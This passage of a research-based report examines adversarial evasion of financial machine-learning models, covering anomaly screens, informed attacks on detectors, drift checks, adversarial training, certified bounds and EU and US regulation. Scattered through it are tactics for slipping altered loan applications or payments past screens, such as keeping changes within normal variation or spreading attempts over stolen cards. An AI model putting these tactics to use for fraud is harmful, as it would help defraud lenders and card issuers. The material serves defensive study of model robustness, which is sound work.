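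Larger changes can go undetected as the number of features grows, because ordinary variation in the other features raises the limit. The last column of the table gives the largest shift in the score, in population standard deviations, for changes at right angles to the record's deviation.

| Features | Typical distance | Limit at 1% false alarms | Longest change below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
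| 2 | 1.41 | 3.03 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.82 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 8.73 | 5.1 |
| 188 | 13.71 | 15.36 | 6.9 |

In the credit model with 188 equal weights, changing every feature by 0.2 standardised units took the default probability from 0.88 to 0.004. If the features are uncorrelated and the change is at right angles to the input's original deviation from the mean, the distance from the mean rises from 13.71 to 13.98, still far below the limit. A more confident flip is easier to detect, but only slightly in this case.

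An attack that ignores how features normally move together can trigger a Mahalanobis screen even if each change is small. For example, if two funds' returns are almost perfectly correlated, changing both by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.1, while changing them by the same amount in opposite directions gives a distance of 1.4.

### The attacker's distance and the data's distance

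Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. They consider a classifier that separates two bell-shaped groups with the same covariance matrix Σ. The classifier in effect uses Mahalanobis distance, while the attacker pays a price C for each unit of straight-line (L2) distance. They prove that the attack increases the classifier's loss by

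tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where d is the number of features, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. An eigenvalue L contributes (CL/(CL − 1))² − 1 to this total, which is large when L is small. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

With C = 0.5, the two-fund matrix gives a loss of 3.005, and the eigenvalue of 4 accounts for 3.000 of it. Two uncorrelated funds with the same variances would give a loss of only 0.02, about 150 times less. The theorem helps explain why checking the entries of the matrix fails. Such a check measures the size of a change in much the same way as the attacker does, while the classifier measures it differently. Using the classifier's measure exposes moves in directions with little variance, but not the 50-feature attack, which stays within the ordinary variation of the data.

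In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, Smirnov (2024) shows how far an attacker can exploit normal variation among records. The attacker sees a record of independent, normally distributed values and must move it by a fixed length R. To do this, the attacker picks a random point at that distance from the record and just as far from the average as the record was. The altered record then follows the same distribution as an unaltered one, unless the original was within R/2 of the average. With 50 features, even a change of length 10, which is more than a typical record's distance from the average, would leave any test practically no better than chance.

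The attacker in this proof chooses the new point at random, but a real attacker would choose one with a good score. One such record may still look ordinary, but many of them would distort the distribution of scores. Smirnov also shows that changes the attacker chooses before seeing the data are much easier to detect, because they add to the data's overall spread.

### Screens tested against attacks

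In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues tested a z-score defence that clipped every numerical value to within three standard deviations of its average before the neural network scored the record. The attack stayed within the data rules and changed only mutable features. Clipping left the PR-AUC at 0.105 on the Lending Club data and lowered it from 0.412 to 0.367 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov.

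Unlike flagging, clipping replaces an extreme value without alerting anyone. Neither would have done much here, because an attack with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations can push a value past three standard deviations only if it was already beyond 2.9. Nearly all the attacker's changes therefore stay within the limits. Clipping also removes genuine extreme values, such as unusually large payments, which can be a sign of fraud. This may explain the losses on the two payment datasets.

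Anomaly screens do catch some attacks. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on four models and 11 tabular datasets. It measured how noticeable the changes were partly by the share of altered records that exceeded a Mahalanobis-distance limit. On a census dataset, FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD pushed nearly all altered records past the limit, while two attacks that look for the smallest straight-line (L2) change pushed only 14 to 46 per cent past it. But on a dataset of breast-cancer measurements, those two attacks pushed 67 to 93 per cent past the limit.

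The near-total detection of FGSM and PGD is weak evidence about how well smaller changes would be detected, because He, Ouyang and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 on features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the Lending Club incomes, that would be $3.3 million. The detection rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how many unaltered records the same cutoff flags, since real data have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

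*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to avoid such a screen. The attack uses a trained variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new records, to encode a record as 8 or 16 numbers. It adjusts those numbers until the classifier's answer changes, then decodes them. Because the decoder learned from ordinary records, its output tends to resemble them. The table shows results for a neural network. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of records that the screen did not flag.

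| Data | Attack | Success rate | Flagged | Successful and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | FGSM | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Census incomes | Autoencoder | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing websites | FGSM | 94.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Phishing websites | Autoencoder | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German credit | FGSM | 98.7% | 78.0% | 21.7% |
| German credit | PGD | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% |
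| German credit | Autoencoder | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

On the census and phishing data, the autoencoder attack escaped the screen far more often than FGSM. On the only credit data in the study, it rarely worked, and plain PGD did much better. He, Stevens and colleagues blame the small dataset, which has only 1,000 loans. Their autoencoder rebuilt only 74 per cent of the categorical entries correctly even without an attack, so about three of the 11 categorical fields in a typical application came out wrong. The altered applications passed the screen, but the changes to them were not small.

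The screen may have been too lenient. It measured distance inside the autoencoder that produced the attacks, so an independent screen might have caught more attacks. The printed formula also compares the Mahalanobis distance with a limit meant for its square. For the German data, that would make the limit 15.5 instead of 3.9. If the program makes the same comparison, the true flagging rates are higher than the published ones.

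*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier study of poisoning, also found that attackers do better when they plan for the screens. It used four standard screens, including an isolation forest, on datasets that included credit approvals. When attackers ignored the screens, at least one screen always gave the attack records the highest outlier scores. When attackers had to keep their records close to ordinary data, most of those records scored well below the most unusual legitimate ones. The test was small, with two attack records and 40 legitimate ones per dataset.

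Nehemya and colleagues tested two detectors on trading data under conditions that unrealistically favoured the defender. They trained both detectors on the exact pattern the attacker added to prices, included it in 10 per cent of both the training and the test windows, and did not let the attacker adapt. A nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each window with the most similar past ones, failed to find the altered windows. A neural network found more of them but raised many false alarms, and both detectors got worse over the six test weeks. The researchers suggest that a detector has to predict normal market behaviour, which is the same hard problem the trading model has to solve.

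These detectors judged one window at a time. Smirnov's result suggests a fixed pattern should be easier to find over many windows. If the pattern shifts a feature by 0.36 standardised units in every window, the feature's average will be off by three standard errors after about 70 separate windows. That is less than a week of trading, although the calculation assumes the pattern stays aligned and the market's normal behaviour doesn't change.

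Devos and colleagues propose a screen for tree ensembles. Each record reaches one leaf in every tree, and most combinations of leaves never occur in the training data. For a housing dataset of 20,600 records, an ensemble of eight small trees has 385,214 possible combinations. The screen compares a new record with the training records that have the same predicted class, finds the one whose leaves match best, and counts the trees in which the two differ. It outperformed isolation forests, the ambiguity score and two other methods at finding altered records.

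It would not catch every tree attack. In the three-tree credit example, raising the stated income from $48,000 to $50,000 changed the leaf in every tree. But an honest applicant with an income of $50,000, the same loan and the same card use would reach the same leaves. If the training data include one such person whom the model classified correctly, the altered record differs from that person's record in zero trees.

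### Attackers who take the detector into account

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detectors for altered images. Two of these, both networks trained on known attacks, caught 98 and 98.5 per cent of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. But on small colour photographs, catching 70 per cent of altered images meant wrongly flagging 40 per cent of unaltered ones.

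Carlini and Wagner then assumed that the attacker knew the detector and treated it and the classifier as one model to fool. The attack succeeded every time on digits, and the average change had to grow by only 10 to 13 per cent. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against an informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The obvious choice of attack objective often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

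There is also a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector that works for all changes up to a distance e can be turned into a classifier that withstands all changes up to e/2. The classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on the record. If it accepts the record, use the label it gives.
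2. If it rejects the record, search everything within e/2 for a record that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a record by at most e/2. The search must find a record, because the original is within reach and the detector accepts it. Any record the search finds is at most e from the original, and within that distance the detector accepts only records that it labels correctly, so the final label is correct.

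The search may take impossibly long, so this is not a practical way to build a credit model, but it is useful for checking whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. A bank should therefore be as sceptical of a claim that a detector catches every attack within a budget of 0.2 as of a claim that a credit model withstands every attack within 0.1.

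The proof covers detectors that examine only the submitted record, so it doesn't limit what a bank can learn from outside evidence, such as a tax return or a second broker's price feed.

Researchers now commonly test detectors against informed attackers. *GraphRectify* (2026) tests its detector with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together, because informed attackers can often bypass detectors that looked reliable. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which also proposes an image detector, reports results under informed attacks at false-alarm rates from 5 to 50 per cent, but even 5 per cent would be unworkable for a card issuer.

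### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

Some published tests of detectors don't measure false alarms. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) criticises an earlier detector because it was tested only on attacked examples. In finance, where attacks are rare, whether a screen is usable depends largely on its false-alarm rate.

Suppose that 10 out of a million payments are attacks, and that a screen catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will need over 800 hours to check them all.

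For half the alarms to be real, the screen could wrongly flag only about one ordinary payment in 111,000. To achieve this, the bank would have to raise the 50-feature Mahalanobis screen's limit from 8.73 to about 10.3. The longest change that stays below the limit would grow from 5.1 to 7.4, so the screen would catch fewer attacks. A high false-alarm rate is more acceptable if the response takes little effort, such as asking the customer to confirm the payment on her phone.

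### What repeated attacks leave behind

The most common drift measure in credit scoring is the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts records into bins and adds up

(p − q) · ln(p/q)

over the bins, where p is a bin's share of current records and q its share of earlier ones. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) quotes the usual rule of thumb: below 0.1 there is no substantial change, and above 0.25 there is.

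Suppose a lender sorts 10,000 applications into ten equal bins by risk score, and ten applicants alter their records to move from the riskiest bin to a safer one. The riskiest bin shrinks from 1,000 to 990, and the safer bin grows to 1,010. The population stability index (PSI) is then 0.00002, which is 5,000 times smaller than a threshold of 0.1. About 650 of the 1,000 riskiest applicants would have to make the same move for the index to reach that threshold.

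A statistical test is more sensitive than the rule of thumb. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the PSI, which lets a lender test whether a change is larger than chance would produce. In the example, chance alone gives a PSI of about 0.0009, or 45 times the effect of the ten altered records. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would start to flag changes at roughly 100 altered records, but it would also flag harmless changes in the mix of applicants. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes how standard tests pick up minuscule changes in large samples. One alternative in the review compares the largest relative change in any bin with a tolerance that the lender chooses. For the ten altered records, that change is 1 per cent.

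A lender can learn more by examining the scores near its threshold, because attacks that stop as soon as the decision flips leave too many records just on the approved side. Suppose 50 applications normally fall in a narrow band on each side of the threshold, and 40 altered ones land in the approved band, bringing it to 90. If all 140 were equally likely to fall on either side, the approved band would contain about 70, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a count of 90 would be unlikely to occur by chance. The ten-bin PSI would rise by only 0.0003. At the European bank where officers retyped applications until they passed, the number of attempts jumped at the cut-off, which this kind of check could have detected.

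Bunching just past the threshold doesn't prove an attack. If a lender tells rejected applicants what they would need to change, some will honestly do just enough to qualify. Attackers can also avoid bunching by going well past the threshold, if they know what larger change to make and can make it.

Black-box attacks that need many queries also leave a series of nearly identical records. Stateful detectors store recent queries and look for such a series. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested one on image classifiers against an attack designed to get around this defence. The attack still succeeded, but only by adding substantial noise to the images. A lender could use such a detector against the 189-query attack on the linear credit model. It is less useful against a fraudster who spreads his attempts over many stolen cards. An attacker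 who practises on a surrogate may submit only one record, which leaves no series to find.

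## What makes a model harder to evade

Besides screening records for anomalies, a bank can train the model differently, change its inputs, check them against outside evidence, or make evasion less profitable. Each measure has drawbacks, and an attacker who knows about a measure can adapt to it.

### Robust to what?

Robustness depends on the model, the attacker's budget and the set of permitted changes. A model f is robust at a record x if f(x′) = f(x) for every permitted record x′ within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test records that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change within the budget.

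A model's measured robustness depends partly on the attack's budget and on which features it may change. In FraudBench, the same network under the same budget did badly on the IEEE-CIS payments when the attack could alter any feature, but held up well when it could alter only mutable ones. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat robustness as partly a property of the test. A supplier's claim that a fraud model is robust means little unless the supplier also states the budget and the permitted changes.

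A model's robustness to evasion depends on how it responds to the worst small change to an input, which makes robustness different from both accuracy and stability under random noise. A model that declines every applicant is perfectly robust, since no change can flip its decision, but no lender could use it. Stability under random noise concerns typical changes, which can have much less effect than the worst one. In the 188-feature credit model, aimed changes moved the logit about 14 times as far as typical random changes of the same size. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns unintended shifts in the data.

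The permitted changes should exclude real improvements, because the score should respond to those. A model that ignores income resists false income statements, but it also ignores real pay rises.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss on past records. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attack:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

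The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered records with their correct labels y. Training has to recompute the attack as the model changes, because an alteration that worked against an earlier version may not work against the current one.

In the 188-feature model, for example, a future defaulter with a logit of +2.0 contributes a loss of ln(1 + e^−2.0) = 0.13. The worst change within a budget of 0.1 lowers her logit to −1.76 and raises the loss to 1.92. The easiest way to reduce that loss is often to shrink the weights an attacker can exploit, even if those weights help the model classify honest applicants.

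Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, applied the idea to card fraud at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. A fraudster controls the raw payment but not the aggregates that the bank computes from it, so their attack changes the payment and passes the effects on:

1. Train an ordinary boosted-tree model.
2. Take a sample of the frauds in the training data, 5 per cent in the final experiments, and search for changes to the amount, time, card or location that lower the fraud score.
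3. Update the aggregates to match the altered payment. Some are slow to recompute, so the program estimates them from tables of past averages or with separate regression models.
4. Continue training with the altered frauds included, attack the new model, and repeat until its performance under attack stops improving.

The budget is measured in points from 0 to 100. Faking a location uses 4 points, changing the amount uses up to 26, and switching to a completely different card uses 49. Melo and colleagues set these values after interviewing fraud experts and call them illustrative.

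One test of adversarial training used six weeks of online payments from a real card network. It measured performance as the area under the part of the ROC curve with at most 1 per cent false alarms, and the ordinary model scored 0.42 on unaltered payments. Moderate attacks cut that model's performance by about 30 per cent, and very aggressive ones reduced it to the level of guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but it lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4 to 7 per cent, a drop of roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

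Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how many frauds are attacks. If the retrained model loses the same 4 to 7 per cent on all frauds, and the ordinary model loses 30 per cent only on attacked frauds, the retrained model does better overall once attacks make up about 13 to 23 per cent of fraud. This calculation is rough because the measure is not a simple average over frauds. A fraudster who knew of the training would look for a change that the search had left out, such as splitting one payment among several cards.

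The loss of accuracy was much larger in the trading experiment by Nehemya and colleagues. Retraining on attacked price windows cut the attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to about 70, but accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70 per cent to just under 60. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the models lost about half their advantage over guessing. Few funds would accept that loss to guard against an attack nobody has yet seen on a live feed.

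### When attacked records score better than clean ones

Melo and colleagues note that a model in their tests cannot perform better under attack than on clean data, because their search never makes a fraud easier to detect. This is a useful check on other published results, some of which fail it by reporting better performance under attack.

The table gives the PR-AUC figures for FraudBench. The attacks on the first three datasets satisfied the implemented data rules and changed only mutable features.

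| Dataset | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network, attacked | Adversarially trained network, attacked | Ensemble, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training protected the network best on the three datasets with data rules. However, its gain on IEEE-CIS was only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and the CCFD figures are based on about ten frauds. The ensemble did badly on all three datasets, and on IEEE-CIS it ranked payments no better than chance.

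On Lending Club and IEEE-CIS, the retrained network scored higher under attack than the ordinary network did with no attack. Perhaps adversarial training also improved its ranking of ordinary records. But the attack uses each record's true label, so the direction of the change can reveal the label, and a network trained on such records may learn to use that clue. Zeng and colleagues compare the defences only under attack, so their figures can't show which explanation is right or how the training affects performance on ordinary applications.

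The results of Niewzwaag and colleagues allow a firmer conclusion. They trained three kinds of model on almost 400,000 Lending Club loans, mixing 80 per cent clean records with 20 per cent attacked ones. The gradient attacks could alter income, the debt-to-income ratio, and the balance and utilisation of revolving credit. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, while salt-and-pepper noise sets some values to their extremes without consulting the model. These are the AUROC figures for logistic regression:

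| Training data | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| With FGSM | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
| With DeepFool | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.858 |
| With a mix of attacks | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |

The largest gain comes when a model is both trained and tested on FGSM attacks. Training on FGSM also helps against DeepFool, slightly more than training on DeepFool does, but it doesn't help against salt-and-pepper noise. The FGSM-trained model seems to lose very little performance on clean data, but it scores higher under attack (0.947) than without it (0.898), so the attack made defaulters easier to find.

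Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack changes the mutable features by a fixed amount, which the retrained model learns to recognise. The attack apparently altered only defaulters' records, since the model classified 86.0 per cent of good borrowers correctly with and without it. The model could therefore identify defaulters by recognising the alteration. A real lender would also receive altered applications from people who go on to repay.

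On a logistic regression, FGSM aimed at making defaulters look safe can only lower their risk scores, which cannot raise the AUROC. The test attack therefore can't have been aimed at the retrained model and was presumably computed on the original one. The figure of 0.947 applies to an attacker who doesn't know that the lender has retrained. An attacker who did know would compute a new attack on the retrained model or a surrogate for it, and these experiments don't show how well that would work. All the AUROC figures are also surprisingly high compared with those of Simonetto and colleagues on loans from the same platform.

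### Limiting what the mutable features can do

A monotone constraint forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases. A lender might require that the predicted default probability never fall as the requested loan grows and never rise as income grows. Common boosted-tree programs offer this as a setting. It removes dips such as a risk score that drops when an applicant asks for $10,000 instead of $9,900, which an attacker could exploit without giving anything up. It doesn't stop an applicant from overstating income, because a higher income is supposed to lower the score. The constraint also keeps the model from learning real patterns in which risk falls and then rises as a feature increases. Very small card payments can mean a thief is testing a stolen number, and very large ones are risky too, so a fraud score that could only rise with the amount would miss the tests.

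Putting less weight on mutable features limits the damage more directly. In a linear model, halving the weights on the features an attacker controls halves the largest shift in score he can cause. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that gradient attacks on all inputs cut the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.78, while attacks with the same budget but limited to mutable features left their neural network's AUROC at about 0.87. Reducing these weights can hurt honest people with short credit histories, for whom stated income may be the best evidence available. A determined applicant can also change supposedly fixed features, for example by renting a tradeline to improve her credit file.

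Cost-aware tree training accounts for how hard each input is to manipulate when selecting a decision tree's splits. Suppose a split on stated income at $50,000 misplaces 30 of 200 past borrowers, and a split on missed payments misplaces 35. Ordinary training selects the income split because it makes fewer errors. But if 15 of the defaulters it places correctly earn between $48,000 and $50,000, and overstating income by $2,000 is easy, it could misplace 45. Missed payments are reported by the credit bureau, so that split still misplaces 35, and the cost-aware method selects it. If all borrowers are honest, this choice produces five more errors than the income split. The method also relies on the lender's estimates of how hard each feature is to change, and an attacker will look for one that is easier to change than the lender assumed.

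### What a certificate guarantees

A certified bound is a proof that no permitted change within the budget can flip a particular decision. For the 188-feature applicant with a logit of +2.0, an exact calculation shows that no permitted change of less than 0.09 per feature can move her below the lender's threshold of 0.20. This is stronger evidence than a failed attack, since a better attack might succeed.

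For a tree ensemble, a quick method adds up the lowest output each tree can give within the budget, which gives a lower bound on the logit. In the earlier three-tree example, an applicant with an income of $48,000 had a logit of +1.5. If she can overstate her income by at most $1,500 and change nothing else, every tree keeps its output and the refusal is certified. If she can add $2,000, the bound falls to −1.6 and the refusal is no longer certified.

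The quick bound can be too pessimistic. One tree might give its lowest output only for loans below $10,000 and another only for loans above $15,000. No single application can produce both outputs, but the bound adds them together. The method may therefore fail to certify a safe decision, though it never certifies an unsafe one. The exact solver of Kantchelian and colleagues avoids this problem but takes more computation. If the model is monotone in every feature an applicant can change, one calculation is enough, because the worst case puts each of those features at its most favourable limit.

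When deciding on an application, the lender sees only the submitted record, not the original. It can still use a certificate to check whether the model would have refused any record within the budget of the submitted one. If there is no such record, manipulation of that size did not change the decision. If there is one, the application is a good candidate for a document check.

A certificate covers only the kinds of change and the size limit that the tester specified. An attacker who knows the limit can make a slightly larger change. For example, a limit of 0.1 standardised units on income doesn't protect against someone who adds $20,000. A certificate also doesn't show that the original decision was right.

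### Shrinking the covariance matrix

For models that use a covariance matrix Σ, shrinkage limits the sensitivity caused by very small eigenvalues. The firm replaces Σ with a blend, for example 90 per cent Σ and 10 per cent a diagonal matrix with the average variance in every diagonal entry.

In the two-fund example, the average variance is 400 basis points, so the smaller eigenvalue rises from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 40 = 43.6. The attack lowers it to 0.9 × 1 + 40 = 40.9, or 40.8 if the firm recalculates the average from the altered matrix. The table shows the effect on the turbulence score, with 9.2 as the limit for a stressed day.

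| | No shrinkage | 10% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller eigenvalue, before and after the attack | 4 → 1 | 43.6 → 40.9 |
| Score when the spread moves 0.30%, before and after | 5.7 → 22.7 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| Spread move needed for an alarm, true matrix | 0.38% | 1.26% |

The attack now raises the score by about 7 per cent instead of quadrupling it. A classifier that uses the logarithm of the eigenvalue also becomes harder to evade, because the attack lowers that logarithm by 0.06 instead of 1.39.

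The firm loses most of its ability to notice when the two funds diverge. The spread between them has a daily standard deviation of 0.126 per cent and would have to move by ten standard deviations to set off an alarm. Resetting the limit to about 7.1 restores a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent but lowers the required move only to just under nine standard deviations, so someone who wants to hide a divergence no longer needs to alter anything.

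Lighter shrinkage is a compromise. With 1 per cent shrinkage, the eigenvalue falls from 7.96 to 4.99, the attack multiplies the score by 1.6, and a spread move of 0.54 per cent triggers an alarm. An attacker who knows that the model uses 10 per cent shrinkage could still fake stress on the 0.30 per cent day by changing that day's prices, but would have to move each fund by about 68 basis points instead of 6. Changes of that size are much easier to find by comparing data feeds.

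### Evidence from outside the model

A firm with three independent price feeds can use the median price. If an attacker alters one feed, the median still lies between the two unaltered prices, so when those differ by half a basis point, the attacker can move the model's input by at most that much. The method fails if the attacker controls two feeds or if all three share a source. It also doesn't protect against real orders, which change the true price everywhere, or against malicious code that alters prices after the comparison. The firm should also compare the prices that reached the model with an outside record.

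Verifying stated income against payslips, tax records or bank statements makes it hard to falsify. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend such checks for influential features, alongside adversarial training. Checking everyone is expensive, but a lender can recalculate each approved application with the income reduced by, say, 15 per cent and ask for documents only if the decision changes. An applicant who knows the rule may forge a payslip or claim an income high enough to pass even after the reduction. Randomly checking some of the other approvals would make the second tactic risky.

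Limits on repeated applications make it harder to find an input change that flips the decision. They would have stopped the 189-query attack on the linear credit model, and they could have exposed the European loan officers who retyped applications until the rating system accepted them. The lender needs to keep every version, compare it with the first, and ask for evidence when a changed entry turns a refusal into an approval. However, a strict limit also blocks people who are correcting honest mistakes, and attackers can respond by spreading their attempts over several identities or stolen cards, or by practising on a surrogate model.

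### Making evasion a bad investment

GAMER, the system that Tan and colleagues developed with a large payment company, aims to make falsifying a payment's features unprofitable. It randomly ignores some features, so a fraudster may pay to alter one that the detector doesn't use. The probability of using a feature is

p = min(1, C/ΔU),

where C is the cost of falsifying the feature and ΔU is what the fraudster gains from doing so if the detector uses it. The detector always uses features that cost more to falsify than they are worth, and uses the others less often the cheaper they are to fake.

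In the paper's example, a successful fraud is worth $50 and falsifying one feature costs $4. If the detector uses that feature, falsifying it raises the chance of success from 20.7 to 37.6 per cent, which is worth $8.44. The formula gives p = 4/8.44, or about 47 per cent. At that rate, the fraudster earns $11.48 per attempt on average whether he falsifies the feature or not, compared with $14.80 if the detector always used it. (The paper prints slightly different results, 45 per cent and $11.34.)

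Ignoring features discards information about honest customers, so GAMER runs two models. One uses every feature, and the other is trained on records with features randomly left out. When their scores differ by an unusual amount, GAMER flags the record as possibly falsified and uses the second model's answer, unless the first model classified the payment as fraudulent. On unattacked IEEE-CIS data, GAMER lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.83 to 0.80. Four versions of adversarial training lowered it to between 0.52 and 0.61.

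For the test on the company's own payments, the models learned from transactions in October and November 2022. The test ran until 28 January 2023, which included the surge of attacks after New Year. F1 scores rose by about a quarter, from 0.534 to 0.666 for a boosted-tree model and from 0.550 to 0.683 for a neural network. Tan and colleagues also report an average improvement of 67.5 per cent from their day-by-day evaluation. Such an average can be much larger than the overall gain if the ordinary model did very badly on some days.

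Adversarial training barely helped against real fraudsters. Four versions were tried on the neural network. One raised the F1 score to 0.583, and the others lowered it slightly. All four trained the network on limited changes to the inputs, whereas the fraudsters made whatever changes were worth the money. This is some of the best evidence on adversarial training in finance because the test attacks came from criminals rather than the researchers' own software.

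Tan and colleagues also report that deploying GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by roughly 20 per cent and that daily attack attempts fell by 10 to 20 per cent. There was no comparison group, so other causes could have contributed. Regulatory data showed attackers moving to other payment platforms, so some of the fraud the company avoided fell on its competitors.

A fraudster who knows how GAMER works can't tell which features it will ignore for a given payment, but he can try again. If an altered payment gets through 30 per cent of the time and each attempt gets a new random draw, five attempts give him an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The company could keep the same draw for each account or limit the number of attempts. GAMER also relies on experts' estimates of what each feature costs to falsify. In simulations with cost errors of up to 300 per cent, the F1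 score fell by an average of only 6.5 per cent, but fraudsters may find a cheap method that the experts never considered.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article also calls adversarial examples or model evasion. A separate paragraph covers ordinary errors and faults, so stability under accidental noise does not satisfy the whole article.

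Article 15 does not specify how large an input change a model must withstand or what minimum score it must reach. The measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. Until those exist, a lender has to choose and defend its own set of permitted changes. The wording also leaves open whether it covers the European loan officers, who were employees, or an applicant who moves her card balance for a day, which may not count as exploiting a vulnerability.

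Point 5(b) of the Act's Annex III classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 15 therefore applies to a consumer credit model, but this entry doesn't bring a card-fraud detector under it. The annex doesn't list trading models or regime classifiers.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems.

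American banks have guidance instead of a specific duty. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 framework. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including the credit and fraud models discussed here. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although the agencies can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

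The guidance recommends testing models on new data, comparing their outputs with real outcomes and monitoring them in use. Its sections on testing, validation and monitoring do not mention adversarial inputs, so a bank could follow them closely and never run an evasion test. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.
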